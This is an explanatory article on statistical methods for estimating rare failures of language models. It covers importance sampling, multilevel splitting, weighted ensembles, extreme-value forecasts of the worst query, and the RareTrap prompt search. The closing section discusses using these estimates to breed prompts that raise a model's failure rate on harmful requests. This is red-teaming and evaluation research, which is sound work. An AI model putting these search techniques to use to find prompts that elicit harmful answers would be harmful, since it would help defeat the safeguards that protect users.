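Suppose the chatbot has two lethal answers, each with a probability of 0.00005. The altered version gives the first in 10 percent of runs but the second only once in a million, so their weights are 0.0005 and 50. A batch of 500 runs nearly always contains only the first answer, and the estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value. About one batch in 2,000 contains the second answer, which raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. The average over many batches is still correct, but the variance is 25 times as large as with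 500 plain runs, even though the altered version fails a thousand times as often.

The tester usually can't see this problem because the failures in a typical batch all have the same small weight, which makes the estimate look precise. Yang and colleagues warn that the tester can't tell from the observed weights whether runs of the altered system underrepresent some other route to failure.

Long answers make large weights more likely. The probability of a language model's answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), so the answer's weight is also a product. If the original model is 5 percent more likely than the altered one to choose each token of a 200-token answer, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

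### How well it works on language models

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests that they had also run 10,000 times each. They drew the answers from a version of each model that they had steered toward unsafe behavior. They report estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, and overall needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain runs.

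The comparison is imprecise for rare failures. A request with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 produces about one failure in the 10,000 reference runs, and one observed failure is compatible with any probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests with no failures in the reference runs. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible number of plain runs.

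Yang and colleagues therefore chose events whose true probability they could calculate, such as whether a given token appears anywhere in a short passage. For each event, they trained an altered copy of the model using a smooth signal, such as the token's average probability, which requires no examples of the event. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. After training, estimates from 128 samples on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95 percent of repeats, averaged over events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

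An error of a factor of 16 is large, but the estimate can still distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion one. It is less clear whether the result carries over to real failures, where the tester must invent the training signal. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding use of the delete command, since the failure can't happen without it. A signal that is too broad wastes samples, and one that ignores some kinds of failure can make the estimate far too low.

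Both methods require access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can't use them on most commercial systems.

### Multilevel splitting

The second approach leaves the system as it is. Multilevel splitting writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level).

Suppose a traffic scenario ends in a crash once in 10,000 runs, and the simulator can save a run partway through and continue it with fresh randomness. The tester starts 1,000 runs, and in 100 of them two cars come within 10 meters of each other. The tester discards the other 900 and makes ten copies of each remaining run, starting from the moment the cars came that close. The copies continue separately, and in 100 of them the cars come within 4 meters. The tester repeats the process with a threshold of 1 meter and then with a crash.

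| Next level | Runs | Weight of each run | Runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 meters | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Within 4 meters | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Within 1 meter | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| Crash | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

This resembles a genetic algorithm because the runs closest to failure survive and multiply, and fresh randomness makes their descendants differ. But here all the runs are of a single candidate, and each copy carries a weight. When a run becomes ten copies, each gets a tenth of its weight. The 100 crashes at the end have a total weight of 0.0001, which is the estimate of p. A genetic algorithm doesn't track these weights, so the share of failures in its final population doesn't show how common they were at the start.

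If the runs at each level were independent, each level would add (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. Four levels give 0.036, so the relative error is about 19 percent. With 4,000 plain runs, the tester would see no crash 67 percent of the time, and reaching a relative error of 19 percent would take about 280,000 plain runs. The advantage is greater for rarer crashes. A crash that happens once in 100 million runs would need eight levels and 8,000 runs for a relative error of 27 percent, while the same error would take 1.4 billion plain runs.

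The real error is larger than the ideal 19 percent because ten copies of one run share the same past and therefore provide less information than ten independent runs.

### Weighted ensembles

A weighted ensemble also copies promising runs, but it keeps some of the others. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from physical simulation. The algorithm starts many answers to the same prompt and pauses them after every few tokens. It sorts the partial answers into bins by how likely each seems to end in failure. It then copies answers in sparse bins and drops some from crowded ones so that every occupied bin holds about the same number, without changing any bin's total weight.

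Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial answers look ordinary and 10 look suspicious. After the first pause, there are 500 ordinary answers, each with a weight of 0.00198, and 500 copies of the suspicious ones, each with a weight of 0.00002. If 25 of the suspicious copies end in failure and no ordinary answer does, the estimated failure rate is 0.0005. If one ordinary answer also fails, the estimate rises to about 0.0025.

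The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, because the algorithm draws each copy in proportion to its weight and every token still comes from the original model. Poor bins do increase the variance, sometimes greatly. Liu and colleagues measured this increase on a small model that writes children's stories, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. The table's figures for plain runs and for the efficiency of Angell and colleagues' method come from applying the same calculation to the published results.

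| Method | Standard deviation of estimates, per 100,000 | Estimates of zero | Efficiency compared with plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins from the model's internal state, later from the toxicity score | 2.0 | 3% | 2.2 |
| Bins from the toxicity score throughout | 4.8 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 7.0 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 3.7 | 11% | 0.62 |
| Plain runs | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |

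Even the best version shown had a standard deviation larger than the probability it was estimating. It was only about twice as efficient as plain runs, compared with the seventyfold gain in the ideal splitting example.

In the second row, bins based on the toxicity score were better than plain runs for finding the failure but worse for estimating how often it happens. With these bins, 94 percent of the estimates included at least one toxic story, compared with 16 percent for plain runs. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the failure can happen would therefore prefer this method.

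Liu and colleagues tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate. For three requests with failure probabilities of 2.6, 3.8 and 0.25 percent, the better weighted ensemble gave average estimates of 2.2, 3.2 and 0.31 percent, which were closer than those from importance sampling. But for the first two requests, estimates from 1,024 plain runs would have varied no more than the ensemble's. The ensemble clearly improved on plain runs only for the rarest failure, and five repeats per request are weak evidence. These failures are also common enough for a thousand plain runs to find.

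Samples from weighted ensembles can also give accurate estimates if the reviewer later changes the definition of failure. In a test on a different story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, which made the event about seven times as common. Using the old samples, the weighted ensembles that used internal states gave estimates within about 2 percent of the reference value. Importance sampling gave an estimate 58 percent too low, because the altered model had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure.

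### Failures that give no warning

Splitting and weighted ensembles both need some sign that a run is getting closer to failure. In traffic, a near-miss score can provide one, but the chatbot that misplaces a decimal point may write a normal answer up to that digit. The partial answers then all look alike, so the algorithm copies some and drops others at random. In the table, random bins are less than a fifth as efficient as plain runs because the copying wastes samples on answers that share the same beginning.

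The ideal sign would be the probability that a partial run will end in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating this is as hard as the original problem, since for a run that hasn't started, the probability is p itself. Training a model to predict it would require examples of failure, which the tester lacks. Liu and colleagues partly address this by using internal states, which grouped partial stories usefully before the toxicity score did. Internal states may therefore contain warnings that aren't visible in a run's text.

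Splitting can also give misleading estimates when its warning sign appears too late for some failures. Suppose half the crashes in the traffic scenario follow a gradual approach and the other half happen when a car 30 meters away suddenly loses control. Splitting copies a run only once the cars are within 10 meters, and by then the car is already out of control. The copying therefore doesn't make sudden crashes more common, and only about one batch in 20 contains one among its first 1,000 runs. The estimate is correct on average, but it is usually about half the true probability and occasionally about ten times the true probability. A weighted ensemble has the same weakness.

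In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a different method that also needs a graded score. The method cuts a finished story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favors extreme scores. Reweighting then recovers the original probabilities. They looked for children's stories that were unusually hard to read, and reached levels of difficulty that never appeared in about 4 million ordinary samples. They say that for properties that are almost always zero, a tester must first construct a smooth substitute that correlates with the property. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

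### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

A developer may also want to know how high p will be for the worst of the many queries that users will send. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, can forecast this from a much smaller test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first find p for each test query. They convert it to a score,

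ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and rank the queries. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. For many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line,

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast p is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2 percent, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7 percent, for the worst of 100,000, which is far higher than the p of any query in the test.

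Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the misses must have been very large. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Because ten queries determine the line, the forecast is sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

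This kind of forecast needs the results of the methods for a single input, so it doesn't replace them. Repeated sampling took too much compute for most of Jones and colleagues' tests, so they mainly used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without sampling. Angell and colleagues designed their estimates partly to fill this gap. The forecast also doesn't identify the worst query, and it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as users' future queries. A genetic algorithm's population doesn't come from that distribution, so its highest failure probabilities can't be used in place of a test set's.

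Many small risks can add up even when no single query looks dangerous, so Jones and colleagues separately forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all queries.

### When the input is what varies

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started this line of work on language models by studying rare inputs. They estimate how likely an input drawn at random from a stated distribution is to trigger a given output, a problem they call low probability estimation. In their setup, the model always chooses its most likely next token, so each input triggers the output either every time or never. They credit Webb and colleagues with asking the same question about image classifiers in 2019.

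One study tested very small models on inputs such as random English words or fragments of computer code. It used about 4 billion random inputs to calculate reference probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling searched for inputs that favored the target token. Another method split the model's internal states into two parts, recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, and counted how many of the billions of combinations would produce the target, without searching for an input that triggered it. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate.

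Importance sampling can't produce a positive estimate if the search finds no triggering input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this happened often for the rarest targets. They applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal states instead. Splitting gave less biased estimates than recombining states, which tended to overestimate. But recombining scored better when the researchers penalized underestimates heavily, because overestimates were then penalized less.

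Splitting can also work on whole prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used a method called RareTrap to look for prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026). RareTrap generates 1,000 random 40-token prompts, keeps the 100 with the most extreme answers, and alters those to create 900 new ones. It accepts an altered prompt only if its answer is at least as extreme as the current level requires. The rule for proposing changes preserves the original distribution within each level, so the method can still calculate how rare the final prompts were.

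RareTrap needs only prompts and answers, so it works on commercial systems. Using 3,700 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, it estimated a probability of 2.3 in 10,000 that a random prompt leads to an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. A tester who ran the same number of random prompts would have a 42 percent chance of seeing no answer that long. Using 1,900 runs of GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, RareTrap estimated a 1.3 percent probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

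These probabilities apply to artificial prompts, not to real use. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the starting prompts for Claude. On other models, changing the source of the random prompts changed the estimate by a factor of up to about 60. Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding on the open models, which removes most variation between runs. The commercial models answered with their usual randomness, so a prompt could survive because of one unusually long answer, in which case the estimate mixes the rarity of the prompt with the rarity of the answer.

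### Could such estimates guide a genetic algorithm?

A genetic algorithm could use an estimate of a prompt's failure probability, p, as fitness, preferably its logarithm, since rare failure probabilities differ by powers of ten. Suppose a mutation raises p from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. In 500 plain runs of each version, there is a 99 percent chance that neither fails, which leaves the search no basis for choosing between them. If an altered model makes every failing answer a thousand times as common, 500 runs of each would rank the mutated prompt first about 97 percent of the time. The search could then improve a prompt long before the original system failed on it.

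In a search, the altered model would have to work for many candidates. Angell and colleagues choose one version and use it for all their requests, which would meet this need. Yang and colleagues train a new one for each event on a fixed input, which would be impractical for thousands of prompts. Even with a shared altered model, at 500 runs per candidate, a budget of 10,000 runs would cover only 20 candidates, so the tester would have to reserve the method for a few promising ones.

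The search would also favor candidates whose failure rates were overestimated. In the example with two lethal answers, one batch in 2,000 gives an estimate a thousand times too high, and a search over a few thousand such candidates would probably rank one with this error at the top. The tester can catch these errors by running the leading candidates on the original system. If the estimated failure rate is 10 percent, 100 plain runs should produce about ten failures.

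No published search appears to have bred its candidates this way. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could guide a search or help choose mutations, but they compared only a fixed set of rewordings. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to divide computing effort among language models that write attacks. RareTrap comes closest. It selects and alters prompts over several rounds, but it ranks each prompt by the answer it received, without estimating how often the prompt fails.
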